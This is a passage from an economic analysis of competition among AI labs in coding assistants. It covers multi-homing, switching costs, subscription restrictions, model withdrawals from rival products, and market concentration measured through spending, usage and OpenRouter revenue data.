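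Users of both assistants used models from at least four labs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular model in each, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second. Users also made substantial use of DeepSeek's models, an older Claude model and an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Fradkin concludes that users didn't regard any one model as the best for coding.

However, the records show only totals for each assistant, not what each user did. Suppose that 60 of an assistant's 100 users use only Claude and 40 use only Gemini. If everyone does the same amount of work, the totals will be the same as if all 100 users multi-homed, giving 60% of their work to Claude and 40% to Gemini. Fradkin's data therefore show that the assistants multi-home, which is enough to give several labs some business, but they don't show how many programmers would have a second lab to turn to.

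Some of the variety may also have come from people trying new or free models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached OpenRouter only after 25 March, at first in a free version with usage limits, and OpenAI was temporarily giving away an early version of GPT-4.1 under the name Optimus Alpha. OpenRouter's customers also aren't typical, because they have chosen a service whose main purpose is to make changing models easy. Fradkin points out that the data exclude apps, such as Cursor, that didn't use OpenRouter or didn't disclose that they did.

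Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues used Microsoft's records of individual customers to study companies that bought access to models through its Azure cloud between July 2023 and June 2025. The share using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% to about 50% over that period. But most of the companies that used at least two models in June 2025 gave more than 90% of their use to one of them. So more than three-quarters of all the companies gave at least 90% of their use to a single model.

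These figures count models rather than labs, which matters a great deal here because OpenAI's were the only widely used models on Azure during the period. A company that used two models was usually buying both from OpenAI. A customer that upgraded from GPT-4 to GPT-4o halfway through a month would also count as using two models that month, even though it had not tried another lab and did not intend to keep both.

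Many customers on OpenRouter also moved to a newer model from the same lab, although they could easily have chosen a rival lab's model. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash was hardly affected.

The Azure data can also miss companies that use models from more than one lab. Microsoft didn't yet offer Anthropic's models on Azure, so a company that bought GPT models there and Claude models from Amazon would appear in the records as a customer of OpenAI alone. Large companies often use more than one cloud. The Azure results could therefore overstate or understate how many companies relied on a single lab, so we can't use them to estimate that number. They also don't separate coding from other uses, such as customer service and translation.

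No newer version of these figures seems to exist. Demirer and colleagues' 2026 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* uses OpenRouter data, and its abstract doesn't mention multi-homing. The Azure data end in June 2025, before most of the growth in coding agents.

### Experimentation or division of labour

Demirer and colleagues think most of the multi-homing they observed was experimentation, in which a company does nearly all its work with one model and sends a little to others to see whether they are better. Companies may instead keep using two models because each is better or cheaper for certain jobs. Many companies that were experimenting might return to a single model once they had decided, whereas dividing the work by job would give the second supplier steadier business.

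The lopsided Azure split is consistent with experimentation, but it doesn't rule out a division of labour, because the Azure records measure use in tokens and jobs vary widely in length. In one week, a programmer might give one model 10 long tasks of a million tokens each and another model 100 quick questions of 5,000 tokens each. The second model would handle 91% of the jobs but only 5% of the tokens, so in the Azure records the programmer would seem to barely use it.

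Demirer and colleagues also report that at "a substantial share" of the companies with several models, a second model accounted for at least 15% of use. That seems like a lot for a trial, especially at a company with a large bill. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know whether the same company kept sending the same kinds of work to its second model month after month, but the published breakdown of companies' use covers only June 2025. The rise in multi-model use over two years fits either explanation, because labs kept releasing models worth trying and also offered a wider range of prices and strengths.

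Notion, Amplify and Vercel asked engineers about this more directly: "For a given task, how do you decide which model to use?" The most common answer, at 44%, was by type of task. Another 26% ran several models and compared the results, 13% used a single model and 11% chose by cost. These answers are self-reported and don't show how much work each model gets. An engineer who sends one job in fifty to a second model could honestly say that they choose by task.

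Different uses favour different models. Demirer and colleagues found that no one model led in every category of use on OpenRouter, and that programmers chose more capable models than people who wanted translations. A company that does both programming and translation has good reason to use two models. A programmer who only writes software has less reason to, but could still use a cheap model for simple edits and an expensive one for hard problems. Most leading labs sell both kinds, so splitting the work this way doesn't have to involve a second lab.

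A low price can lead programmers to use a second lab's model, at least for a while. In late August 2025, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a fast, inexpensive coding model that Roo Code's users could run for free. Within a week it had a large share of OpenRouter's traffic, yet use of the other leading models kept to its earlier trend. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the new model enlarged the market. Existing users may have kept their usual model and used the free one for extra work, but an influx of new OpenRouter users would have produced the same pattern.

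Using agents from several labs on the same job is probably still unusual outside groups like the one Notion and its partners surveyed. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% of survey respondents used AI agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier. It concludes that most people are settling into workflows with one agent and a human reviewer. Someone who works this way can still use different agents for different jobs.

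Some of this variety may be temporary. More than half of the respondents to a survey by Notion, Amplify and Vercel reported at least some movement toward fewer AI tools in their organization, as we would expect if companies had been trying several tools before choosing. But a company that settles on Copilot can keep using models from three labs, while one that settles on Claude Code will normally use only Anthropic's. The survey asked about tools, so we can't use it to determine which is more common.

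The direct answers suggest that using more than one provider in 2026 is more than experimentation, at least among engineers who work closely with AI. There is much less evidence that they divide their work evenly among labs. None of these surveys or studies includes data on a company's spending on each lab over a year or more, which would settle the matter.

### What a small second supplier is worth

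A company that gives a second lab 10% of its work can get more than 10% of the benefit of having two suppliers. It has already signed a contract, completed a security review, set up accounts and taught some of its programmers to use that lab's assistant. If the first lab fails, the company can move the rest of its work to the second without starting from scratch.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI coding assistant helps each of a company's 100 programmers produce $50 more a day. Losing the assistant would cost the company $5,000 per working day. If bringing in an unfamiliar supplier takes 20 working days and moving everyone to one already in use takes 2, having a second supplier saves 18 days, or $90,000. With a 5% chance each year of losing the main supplier without warning, this protection is worth an average of $4,500 a year. Second-supplier subscriptions for ten programmers at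 $20 a month each would cost $2,400 a year, so they would be worth buying as insurance. Subscriptions for all 100 would cost $24,000 a year, so the company would need another reason to buy them. A few subscriptions to a second supplier may therefore be sensible even for a company that strongly prefers its first.

Already having a second supplier helps less if the main supplier gives plenty of notice before cutting a company off. OpenAI announced its proposed cut-off of Cursor about eleven weeks ahead, which would have given the company in this example time to bring in a new supplier before losing the old one. A second supplier helps more with a sudden outage or a suspended account, but only if programmers can switch before the problem is over.

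Experimentation may prepare a company better for such an emergency than a division of labour does. A company that regularly gives two labs' models the same jobs and compares the results knows how well the second model would handle its main work. A company that sends the second model only simple edits may discover during an outage that it handles large changes poorly. Usage records could still make this company look more committed to using several providers, even though its fallback is worse.

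Few engineers seem to choose models with outages in mind. When Notion, Amplify and Vercel asked respondents for their three most important considerations in choosing a model for production, only 20% picked reliability, while 67% picked accuracy or quality and 53% picked cost. Many of those who have a fallback probably found it while looking for a better or cheaper model.

The fallback must also come from a different lab and have enough capacity for the extra work. If a programmer uses both Claude Code and a Claude model in Cursor, Cursor protects against a fault in Claude Code's own software, but a fault in the Claude models would affect both tools. A supplier that does 10% of a company's work would have to do ten times as much to replace the main supplier. Rival labs may easily meet one company's request for that much capacity, but if a leading lab fails, its other customers will need more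 capacity from the same few rivals on the same day.

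## What it costs to switch, and how AI labs raise that cost

Moving work from one lab to another can take a customer much more than paying for a new subscription. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, says switching costs arise from any investment a buyer makes in one seller and would have to repeat for another. With coding assistants, most of that investment is time spent approving a supplier, writing instructions for its agent and learning to work with it.

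### Three customers change labs

A company whose software sends requests to a Claude model through OpenRouter can switch to a GPT or Gemini model by changing one line of text, the model name sent with each request. Its account, billing arrangement and the address that receives the requests stay the same. Connecting a coding assistant to a service like OpenRouter takes little more work. GPUHub, which runs such a service, asks Cursor users to enter a web address, a model name and a key that identifies the customer.

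The company would have to edit that line occasionally even if it stayed with Anthropic, because providers retire old models. According to *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*, requests for Claude Opus 4 on Snowflake's data platform would fail after 1 May unless customers changed the model name. Checking the new model's work takes more effort than editing the line. Instructions adjusted to suit one model may work less well with another, so a careful customer reruns some past jobs before moving everything.

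A programmer who pays $20 a month for Claude and works in Claude Code has to buy a ChatGPT subscription, install Codex and give up the rest of the month on the old plan to switch. The code can stay in the same folder because both assistants can work there, and the programmer can copy most standing instructions across as plain text.

Safety settings take longer to replace. Vaughan (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 Enters the Arena*, advises Codex users to stay with OpenAI's model when a job depends on Codex's sandbox, hooks or approval rules. The sandbox limits what the agent's commands can access, hooks are scripts that run automatically at set moments, and approval rules determine which actions need the user's permission. Anyone who leaves Codex or Claude Code has to set up equivalents elsewhere. If the whole switch takes three hours and the programmer values an hour at $75, the switch costs $225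 in time and at most $20 in unused subscription.

Before a company with 1,000 programmers can switch labs, its security staff must review how the new lab will handle the company's code, and its lawyers must negotiate a contract. Some industries have further requirements, such as the special agreement that American health-care companies need with suppliers that handle patient records. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* describes a Claude Code configuration for these companies, but under that configuration the agreement doesn't cover use through an outside cloud or a gateway (a service that passes requests on to models). A hospital group that relies on this configuration therefore can't use an aggregator's one-line switch.

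The company must then move what it has built around its old provider. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) warns that prompts, project rules, tools, tests, memory and agent workflows can all come to depend on one provider. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) asserts that switching costs rise quickly once a team builds its reviews, tests and tools around one model, but offers no evidence.

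Tests make switching models harder mainly when they expect one model's exact wording or its way of requesting tools. A test that checks whether software works is equally useful whichever model wrote the code. A collection of sample jobs for judging models even makes switching easier, because a company can give the same jobs to a rival's model and see where it fails.

Suppose the reviews and contract take 500 staff hours, converting prompts and tools takes 1,000, and each of the company's 1,000 programmers loses two and a half hours to learning new habits. At $75 an hour, the switch costs $300,000, or $300 per programmer, which is only slightly more than the lone programmer's $245. But the lone programmer can switch in an afternoon, while the company may need months and the consent of several departments.

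### Cheap at first, expensive later

A rival with an equally good assistant would have to save this company more than $300 per programmer to win its business. The current lab can therefore charge more than the rival without losing the customer. Labs know this in advance, so they have a reason to charge low prices while a customer is choosing and high prices afterwards, a pattern Klemperer calls "bargain-then-ripoff".

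Suppose each of two labs spends $1,000 a year to serve one programmer, and a company needs an assistant for two years. In the second year, the rival lab loses money if it charges less than $1,000. Switching would cost the company another $300, so its current lab can charge just under $1,300. In the first year, both labs compete for that $300 profit, which pushes the first-year price down to $700. Over two years the company pays $2,000 per programmer, the same as if switching were free.

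Klemperer says customers usually do worse than this. Buyers who expect to be locked in consider future prices as well as today's. A low opening price therefore attracts fewer of them, and firms have less reason to offer one. If the opening price fell only to $850, the company would pay $2,150 in all. In most theoretical models, switching costs raise profits, although Klemperer found little convincing evidence of this from real markets. In their longer survey, *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer acknowledge that the early contest for customers can be even fiercer than ordinary competition.

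A better model can win customers just as a discount can. If the rival's new model is worth an extra $400 a year per programmer, the current lab would have to charge less than $900 to keep the company, which is below its costs. Labs replace their models often, so such gaps in quality open regularly. But at $400 a year, the $300 switch takes nine months to pay for itself, so a customer who expects the old lab to catch up within six months should stay.

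A company that uses both labs has already paid much of the cost of switching. If moving the rest of its work would cost only $50 per programmer, its main lab can charge no more than $1,050 in the second year. Using both labs therefore limits price rises even if the second lab does little of the work. It also gives labs less reason to offer a cheap first year, because they can earn less from raising prices later.

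High switching costs don't necessarily lead one firm to dominate a market. Klemperer describes a "fat-cat" effect that arises when firms must charge old and new customers the same price. Suppose a lab can charge its existing customers $1,300, or charge everyone $1,000 and gain 500 new customers who are each worth $150 in later profit. A lab with 1,000 existing customers would give up $300,000 to gain $75,000, so it keeps its price high. A lab with 100 would give up only $30,000, so it charges the lower price. Large labs therefore tend to lose market share to small ones.

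This helps a challenger most when many customers are choosing for the first time. Most programmers already use a coding agent, so a new lab would have to win most of its users from other companies, and those users would face switching costs. And a leading lab that can offer discounts only to newcomers can compete for them without lowering prices for its existing users.

### Why labs want to sell more than a model

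Narayanan and Kapur expect labs to raise switching costs deliberately, because selling the output of nearly interchangeable models won't repay what the industry is spending. They cite projections of $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. If AI companies kept 5% of their revenue as profit and had to recover that investment in five years, they would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion in revenue each year.

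The essay's historical comparison supports the same conclusion. Railways, electricity, telecoms and airlines needed enormous investment, but the companies that built them mostly ended up with thin profits. Makers of business software have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, partly because customers find their products painful to replace. Cloud computing also needed heavy investment, but it escaped thin margins by becoming more like software, charging customers to move data out and offering discounts to those who commit to spending more. The essay notes that Mihir Kshirsagar, a colleague at Princeton, disagrees about the history and thinks regulation was the main reason that railway, electricity and telecoms companies captured so little of the value they created.

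Narayanan and Kapur therefore expect labs to move "up the stack", away from selling raw model output. A product such as Claude Code is one step up. Services that work inside a company's records are higher, and the digital workers that a company might be unable to fire are at the top. They suggest that Claude Tag, which Anthropic released in June 2026, may be the first product from a major AI company designed to work more like a digital worker than a tool.

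The essay covers business software in general, and the five ways it describes of keeping customers don't all work equally well for coding. One is to add material to a model that builds up as a particular customer uses it, such as memory, indexed documents and custom skills (reusable instructions for particular jobs). Labs keep less of a customer's material in coding than in many other kinds of office work, because the main product is code in files that the customer controls. Switching would be harder if agents ran on a lab's own servers and kept their memory there.

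Add-ons have so far done little to keep customers from switching. Narayanan and Kapur consider OpenAI's GPT store unsuccessful and the market for Claude plugins too thin to create much of a switching cost. They think labs could gain a stronger advantage by training on customers' code and on records of agents at work. Most companies have been reluctant to allow this, but one willing customer in each industry might be enough for labs to start.

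Long contracts, prepaid credits and discounts for committed spending can discourage coding customers from switching, just as they can other customers. According to the essay, bundling is more powerful, because Microsoft and Google can add AI to software that employers already buy. But bundling has not been enough to keep Copilot in the lead among programmers. In JetBrains' surveys, the share using GitHub Copilot at work fell from 29% to 21% in a year, despite Microsoft's existing contracts with large employers.

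The effect of habit is harder to assess. Narayanan and Kapur worry that people will lose the ability to work unaided, or become attached to one model's manner, as users showed when they pressed OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. A programmer who can no longer write code alone needs an assistant, but it could come from any lab. They also argue that buyers who can't judge quality tend to stay with a supplier they trust. This should matter less for a small fix that a test can check than for the design of a large system, whose faults may take years to appear.

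The last method on the essay's list, charging for results, lets a lab profit from customers it already holds. The essay's example is a fee for each customer-support request an agent resolves. For coding, the equivalent might be a fee for each bug fixed. Customers could put several bugs into one request, and a lab could count a bug as fixed when it had only hidden the symptom.

### Discounts that work only in the lab's own program

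The clearest attempt so far to tie programmers to a lab's own product involves subscriptions. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor, estimates that heavy users of agents got roughly 15 to 30 times as much use per dollar from Claude subscriptions as from Anthropic's API. At that rate, a $100 plan could cover work that would otherwise cost $1,500 to $3,000. Zed sells access to models itself, but even a much smaller discount would give programmers a strong reason to use the programs it covers.

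Some programmers used their discounted Claude subscriptions outside Claude Code. VentureBeat reported that OpenCode allowed this by making its requests look as if they came from Claude Code. On 9 January 2026, Anthropic blocked this without notice. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a programmer's account of the day, reproduces the error message, which began, "This credential is only authorized for use with Claude Code". That programmer normally worked in Claude Code and kept OpenCode as a "Plan B", so the block made the backup much less useful without affecting the main program.

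Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said the main reason for the block was technical instability. Anthropic also cited engineering constraints when it stopped letting subscribers use their plans with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and required pay-as-you-go billing instead. According to TechDefused, OpenClaw's creator, who had by then joined Anthropic's main competitor, accused the company of copying popular features into its own closed program before locking out the open one. Both explanations could be true, since programs that run agents all night strain a flat-price plan, and keeping them out also protects Claude Code from competition.

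In May 2026, Anthropic announced a broader change, due to start on 15 June. People who ran Claude Code through outside programs such as Zed would no longer draw on their normal subscription limits. Instead, they would get a separate monthly credit of $20, $100 or $200, depending on their plan, and Anthropic would charge their use against it at full API prices. Anthropic paused the change on 15 June, according to its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026). In October it added monthly API credits to some plans and left the subscription rules as they were.

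The pause didn't help everyone. Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, describes connecting a Claude subscription to an agent called Pi in July and being billed per token by Anthropic. Anthropic's treatment of an outside program seems to depend on whether the program runs Anthropic's harness or replaces it. Anthropic lets subscribers sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code inside another company's product, but it doesn't let other companies offer a Claude login in their own programs or send requests through their users' subscriptions.

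These rules make it expensive to use one neutral program and choose a lab for each job, though programmers can still leave Anthropic, since OpenAI sells subscriptions for Codex too. A programmer who wants cheap access to both labs' models needs two subscriptions and has to use Anthropic's harness for Claude. OpenAI has been more permissive, at least in JetBrains' editors, where JetBrains says customers can use Codex with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription.

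### Withdrawing models from a rival's product

A lab can also stop supplying an assistant that competes with its own. In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew most of the Claude capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf, a coding assistant that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had less than five days' notice. OpenAI gave Cursor about eleven weeks' notice, the most its contract allowed.

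Cursor's users can replace OpenAI's models by picking another lab's from a menu. OpenAI advises users who want to keep its models after the planned cut-off to connect their own API key, or to install Codex inside Cursor and sign in with a ChatGPT subscription. A personal key works for Cursor's local chat and agent features, at API prices. Popular AI points out that it can't restore all of Cursor's most convenient features, because several depend on access that Cursor arranges.

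Losing OpenAI's models may do Cursor little immediate damage. Hart (2026), in *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12*, reports that Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell put OpenAI's share of the company's AI traffic at only 5%. Truell had reason to play down the loss, and that 5% could still include jobs for which some customers strongly preferred OpenAI. But if the figure is right, most of Cursor's work was already going to other models, and OpenAI had less power over the company than its prominence suggests.

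IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal makes access to models a means of hurting competitors and pushes the market toward models and harnesses that come as a pair. Narayanan and Kapur cite AI researcher Nathan Lambert's related prediction that leading labs will let their API businesses decay to protect more profitable products. If that happens, aggregators and independent assistants could lose access to the best models, and their customers could no longer switch to those models by changing one line of text.

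European law offers little help when a supplier withdraws its service. Constantin notes that the EU's rules on switching cloud providers protect only customers who want to leave.

### Editors that host several labs' agents

Other companies are making it easier to switch. Zed, JetBrains and others are developing the Agent Client Protocol, an open format for communication between a code editor and an agent. With this common format, editor makers don't have to build a separate connection for every agent, and a programmer can replace Claude Code with Codex while keeping the same editor, shortcuts and screen layout. JetBrains' customers can use the protocol to add dozens of agents beyond those built into its editors.

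The common protocol lets people keep their editor and habits when they switch agents, but it doesn't transfer an agent's accumulated memory or make one lab honour another's subscription. Although the protocol made switching technically easy, Anthropic could still make it expensive. Its May plan would have charged people more for using Claude Code through the protocol, while the price of running it directly stayed the same. As a workaround, Zed suggested running Claude Code in a command-line window inside the editor.

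Zed and JetBrains profit when customers can change agents without changing editors, so they have a reason to maintain the protocol even if the largest labs lose interest. They also sell their own AI services, which gives labs a reason to treat them as rivals.

### A weekend in July 2026

Codex's growth in July 2026 suggests that many individual users can switch coding assistants quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on Thursday 9 July. Codex had 6 million users by that Sunday and 7 million about a day later, according to figures from its team collected in Latent Space's *Codex usage up >10x in 6 months to 7M users*.

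Every's *The Urge to Merge (ChatGPT and Codex)* (2026) reported that Anthropic responded within days by resetting every user's allowance, and that some people saw this as an attempt to stop them leaving for OpenAI. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI reposted the announcement with the words "I smell fear." Anthropic also extended subscribers' access to its Fable 5 model and kept Claude Code's weekly limits 50% higher through 19 July. Willison (2026) attributed the extension to the strength of OpenAI's new model. Anthropic had limited access because it was unsure how much computing capacity it would have, so it may also have found that it had enough to extend access.

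Anthropic would have had little reason to give its subscribers more for the same price if they had been firmly locked in. The jump in Codex users is weaker evidence of switching. Some of the new users had probably never paid for Claude, and others may have added Codex while keeping their old assistant. In JetBrains' surveys, the share of programmers using Claude Code roughly doubled during the first half of the year, so Codex's growth over that period didn't depend on Claude Code shrinking.

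The figures are also counts of users, who can try a new assistant on their own. A company with 1,000 programmers could have switched that weekend only if it had already approved OpenAI as a supplier. Otherwise, it might still have been arranging the security review when Anthropic's offer ended.

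## Market shares: concentration and turnover

To tell whether one lab is pulling ahead of the others, we need to know how customers divide their spending and work among the labs, and whether the same lab keeps the lead. We can't learn either from a one-day jump in users, such as the roughly one million that Codex gained in July 2026.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of every firm's squared percentage share of the market. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, US antitrust agencies consider a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, just as the earlier calculation gave the effective number of labs behind one programmer's work.

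### What companies spend

The most widely reported figures on business spending come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. Its yearly report, *2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic's share of companies' spending on API access rose from 40% in 2025 to 55% in September 2026, while OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31% and Google's fell from 21% to 9%.

The three shares for 2025 give 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770. The other 12% of spending can add at most 144, so the HHI was about 2,800. For 2026, the sum is 55² + 31² + 9² = 4,067, and the last 5% can add at most 25, so the HHI was about 4,100. Anthropic's growth accounts for the whole increase, which took the market in one year from the equivalent of about three and a half equal-sized labs to about two and a half.

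Concentration rose while many companies were using several models. This practice may have slowed the rise, but a company can start buying from a second lab and still send most of its new spending to the first.

Google's API sales may have grown even though its share shrank. Menlo estimates that total annual business spending on using AI grew from $33 billion to $177 billion. If API spending grew at the same rate, Google's API sales more than doubled.

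The polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 decision-makers at US companies for the report between 8 and 26 September, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元* (岳, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the findings. In a sample of that size, a few very large customers can move the dollar shares by several points. Menlo is also an investor in Anthropic and, on its website, congratulates the company on going public.

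Another venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, surveyed 100 executives at very large companies and found that OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. For 2026, the executives expected 53% to go to OpenAI and 18% each to Anthropic and Google. Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI, so each firm's survey favours a company it partly owns.

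The surveys may also differ because they cover different customers and dates. Menlo's shares are for API access in September 2026, while the other survey covers all spending on models and came out earlier, when Anthropic was smaller. The two surveys' results are much closer on concentration than on which lab leads. The executives' forecast implies an HHI of about 3,500, not far below Menlo's 4,100.

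Anthropic's position also depends on what companies are buying. In a VentureBeat survey, 33% of the 162 companies that named a main platform for running their agents chose OpenAI's, 24% chose Google's and 11% chose Anthropic's (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*).

Anthropic looks strongest in coding. Menlo estimates that spending on coding tools is $34 billion a year, of which $24 billion goes to the labs' own agents, up from $1 billion the year before. Spending on other companies' tools grew 2.9-fold, to $10 billion, so the labs' share rose from roughly a quarter to about 70%. Some of that $10 billion also reaches the labs, because companies such as Cursor buy models from them.

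Rojas reports that two companies hold that 70% between them, and that one of their assistants has more than half of the whole market. The companies are Anthropic, with Claude Code, and OpenAI, with Codex. Claude Code is almost certainly the larger, given its lead in other surveys. Codex would then have less than 20%, and the HHI for coding tools would be at least 50² + 20² = 2,900.

### An earlier leader lost its position

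Menlo's older surveys show that a large share can shrink quickly. Willison (2024) quotes the firm's 2024 report, in which OpenAI's share of the business market fell from 50% to 34% in a year while Anthropic's doubled to 24%. heise online's *Changing of the guard* reports that Anthropic had passed OpenAI by mid-2025.

| Survey | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12% | 50% | – |
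| 2024 | 24% | 34% | – |
| Mid-2025 | 32% | 25% | 20% |
| Late 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| September 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% |

*Menlo Ventures' estimates of shares of business use of, or spending on, AI models. The samples and methods changed between surveys, so small differences mean little.*

In 2023, OpenAI had about half the market and no close rival, much as Anthropic does now. Two years later, OpenAI's share had fallen to a quarter. Menlo attributed part of the change to companies that moved from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the newer model became the best available. OpenAI's lead did not sustain itself, but the market was much smaller then, and companies had built less around any one lab's products.

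### Counting programmers and code

JetBrains' surveys measure how many programmers use each tool, not how much is spent on it. Between January and mid-2026, the share using Claude Code at work rose from 18% to 39% and the share using Codex from 3% to 16%, while Cursor's fell from 18% to 12% and Copilot's was down to 21%. The mid-2026 survey ended in July, so it probably caught little of that month's surge in Codex use.

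The percentages for the listed tools add up to about 110%, because one programmer can use several tools. Dividing each percentage by that total gives rough market shares and an HHI of about 2,100. That is half the HHI for API spending, partly because it treats every tool as a separate competitor. A programmer who uses a Claude model in Cursor counts toward Cursor's share, although Anthropic may earn money from the work.

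Counting people also gives a light user the same weight as someone who runs agents all day. Menlo reports that newer companies built around AI receive 96% of coding spending. If it counts Copilot among the older software companies' products, Copilot receives at most 4% of that spending, even though about a fifth of programmers use it at work.

The most lopsided figure comes from Amplifying, which attributes 83% of the work by coding agents in public GitHub projects to Claude Code. Amplifying counts only work that agents sign, for instance by naming themselves in the description of a change. If two agents each made 1,000 changes, but one signed 90% of them and the other signed 20%, Amplifying would count 900 changes by the first and 200 by the second. The first would appear to have an 82% share when its true share was half.

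Some of the series also break when an agent changes how it signs its work, so a sudden rise or fall may not reflect a change in use. Public projects leave out most of the code that companies write. The 83% is good evidence that people use Claude Code heavily in public projects, but it doesn't show that Claude Code has 83% of the market.

### Tokens and revenue give different leaders

In weekly records from the aggregator OpenRouter, Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in 2025. The shares of individual models changed even faster. The ten most-used models at the end of the study had only 20% of the market four months earlier, and none had existed ten months earlier.

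*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) also uses OpenRouter data but ranks labs by revenue. Zhang and colleagues found that Anthropic led in 106 of the 116 weeks up to May 2026, with a share ranging from a third to two-thirds. The HHI averaged 3,500 in the last quarter of that period. Three labs each held more than 5% of revenue throughout the final year. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a "persistent oligopoly without tipping".

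Both findings can be true because a lab can lead in tokens with a cheap or free model that brings in little revenue, such as xAI's Grok Code Fast 1. The gap between tokens and revenue has since widened as use of cheap open-weight models has grown. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), the four leading US labs' share of OpenRouter's tokens fell from 62% in January 2026 to 23% in July, although their token volume nearly tripled.

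Revenue is the better measure of whether rivals can pay for their next models. Even by that measure, Anthropic's lead isn't secure. On 30 November 2026, OpenRouter customers spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time that year, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026), though this was a single day on one service.

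### Models fade faster than labs

Zhang and colleagues tracked individual model versions, each with fixed parameters and a release date. They called a version "frontier" if it ranked in the top tenth of available versions by capability when it was released. After a launch period of about four weeks, the typical frontier version lost half its share of revenue in 12 weeks and three-quarters in 20. A year later, it had about 4% of its starting share left.

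The version lost its position relative to newer models, though it hadn't become worse and its price had usually stayed the same. Its revenue in dollars hardly fell, because spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over the same year.

Zhang and colleagues estimated where the lost share went by studying older versions whose prices had not changed. They assumed that these versions' appeal stayed constant, so any fall in their share had to come from better alternatives. Newer versions from rival labs took about four-fifths of the lost share, and newer versions from the same lab took 10% to 14%. If customers prefer to stay with a lab they already use, the same lab's newer versions take about a third.

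The estimate that rivals took four-fifths was fairly stable across different minimum ages for the versions used for comparison. Rivals took 76% to 90% with minimum ages between 12 and 45 weeks, and 53% with a minimum of one year, though few versions that old existed early in the study.

Labs with stable market shares could produce almost the same result, so this doesn't show that labs are constantly losing their customers to each other. Suppose four labs each have 25% of the market and release equally good models equally often. When a version loses share to the next round of releases, three-quarters of the loss goes to the other three labs. But each lab's next version also wins customers from the others, so all four labs keep their 25%.

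A model version can lose most of its market share while its lab stays ahead. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for more than 80% of spending on OpenRouter. Within a month of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release, the older model's share had fallen by three-quarters. Anthropic kept its position by replacing its own model before a rival could. It released 8 of the 30 frontier versions that entered the market during the main study period, typically a week after a rival's frontier release.

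A lab's lead in capability lasts much longer than one version's sales. Zhang and colleagues studied 47 releases that sharply raised a lab's capability relative to the average of the five leading labs. The typical advantage was 0.51 standard deviations of capability in the month of release, 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. They estimate that a lead halves in roughly 12 to 17 months, though the estimate is imprecise. The lab's extra revenue did not measurably decline within a year, but that estimate is even less certain.

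### How customers weigh capability against price

Zhang and colleagues explain the speed of this turnover with a logit model, a standard way to describe choices among competing products. Each customer picks the version with the best combination of capability and price, plus a random element for how well it happens to suit the customer's work. A version's share of use, compared with that of another version, is then

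share of A / share of B = exp[θ × (capability of A − capability of B)] × (price of A / price of B)^−λ.

θ measures how strongly customers respond to capability, and λ measures how strongly they respond to price. Zhang and colleagues built their capability scale from benchmark scores. They also adjusted for each model's speed, the amount of text it can handle, and the lab that made it.

The estimated value of θ is 2.74, so a version that is one standard deviation more capable than another at the same price would have about 15 times its share (exp(2.74) ≈ 15). A version with an advantage of a quarter of a standard deviation would have about twice the share. A small technical lead can therefore produce a large gap in sales without any network effect, and the gap can reverse just as easily when a rival releases something better.

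The response to price is harder to estimate, because labs rarely change their prices and may charge more for models with advantages that benchmarks don't measure. Estimates of λ range from 0.69 to about 2, depending on the method. If a version's price doubled, its share relative to a rival's would fall to 62% of its previous level under the lowest estimate and 25% under the highest.

The model also predicts how quickly a version loses market share. Frontier capability rose by about 1.03 standard deviations a year, so an ordinary frontier version with a small share should keep about 6% of that share after a year. The direct accounting gave about 8%. The model predicts that a lab with 27% of the market would keep about an eighth of that share a year after it stopped releasing AI models.

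Zhang and colleagues tested the model further by estimating θ separately for 12 uses. Programming had the highest value, at 3.0, and frontier versions lost half their share of programming work in nine weeks. In role-play, where capability matters less, that took 29 weeks. The model predicted the pace of decline well on average, but not for translation, where versions didn't lose share at all.

Coding customers seem unusually quick to move to a better model, because failed tests reveal a weak model's mistakes and an agent that works through hundreds of steps has many chances to go wrong. This makes a lead in coding valuable, but a lab can easily lose it when a competitor releases a better model.

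### The customers who switch most easily

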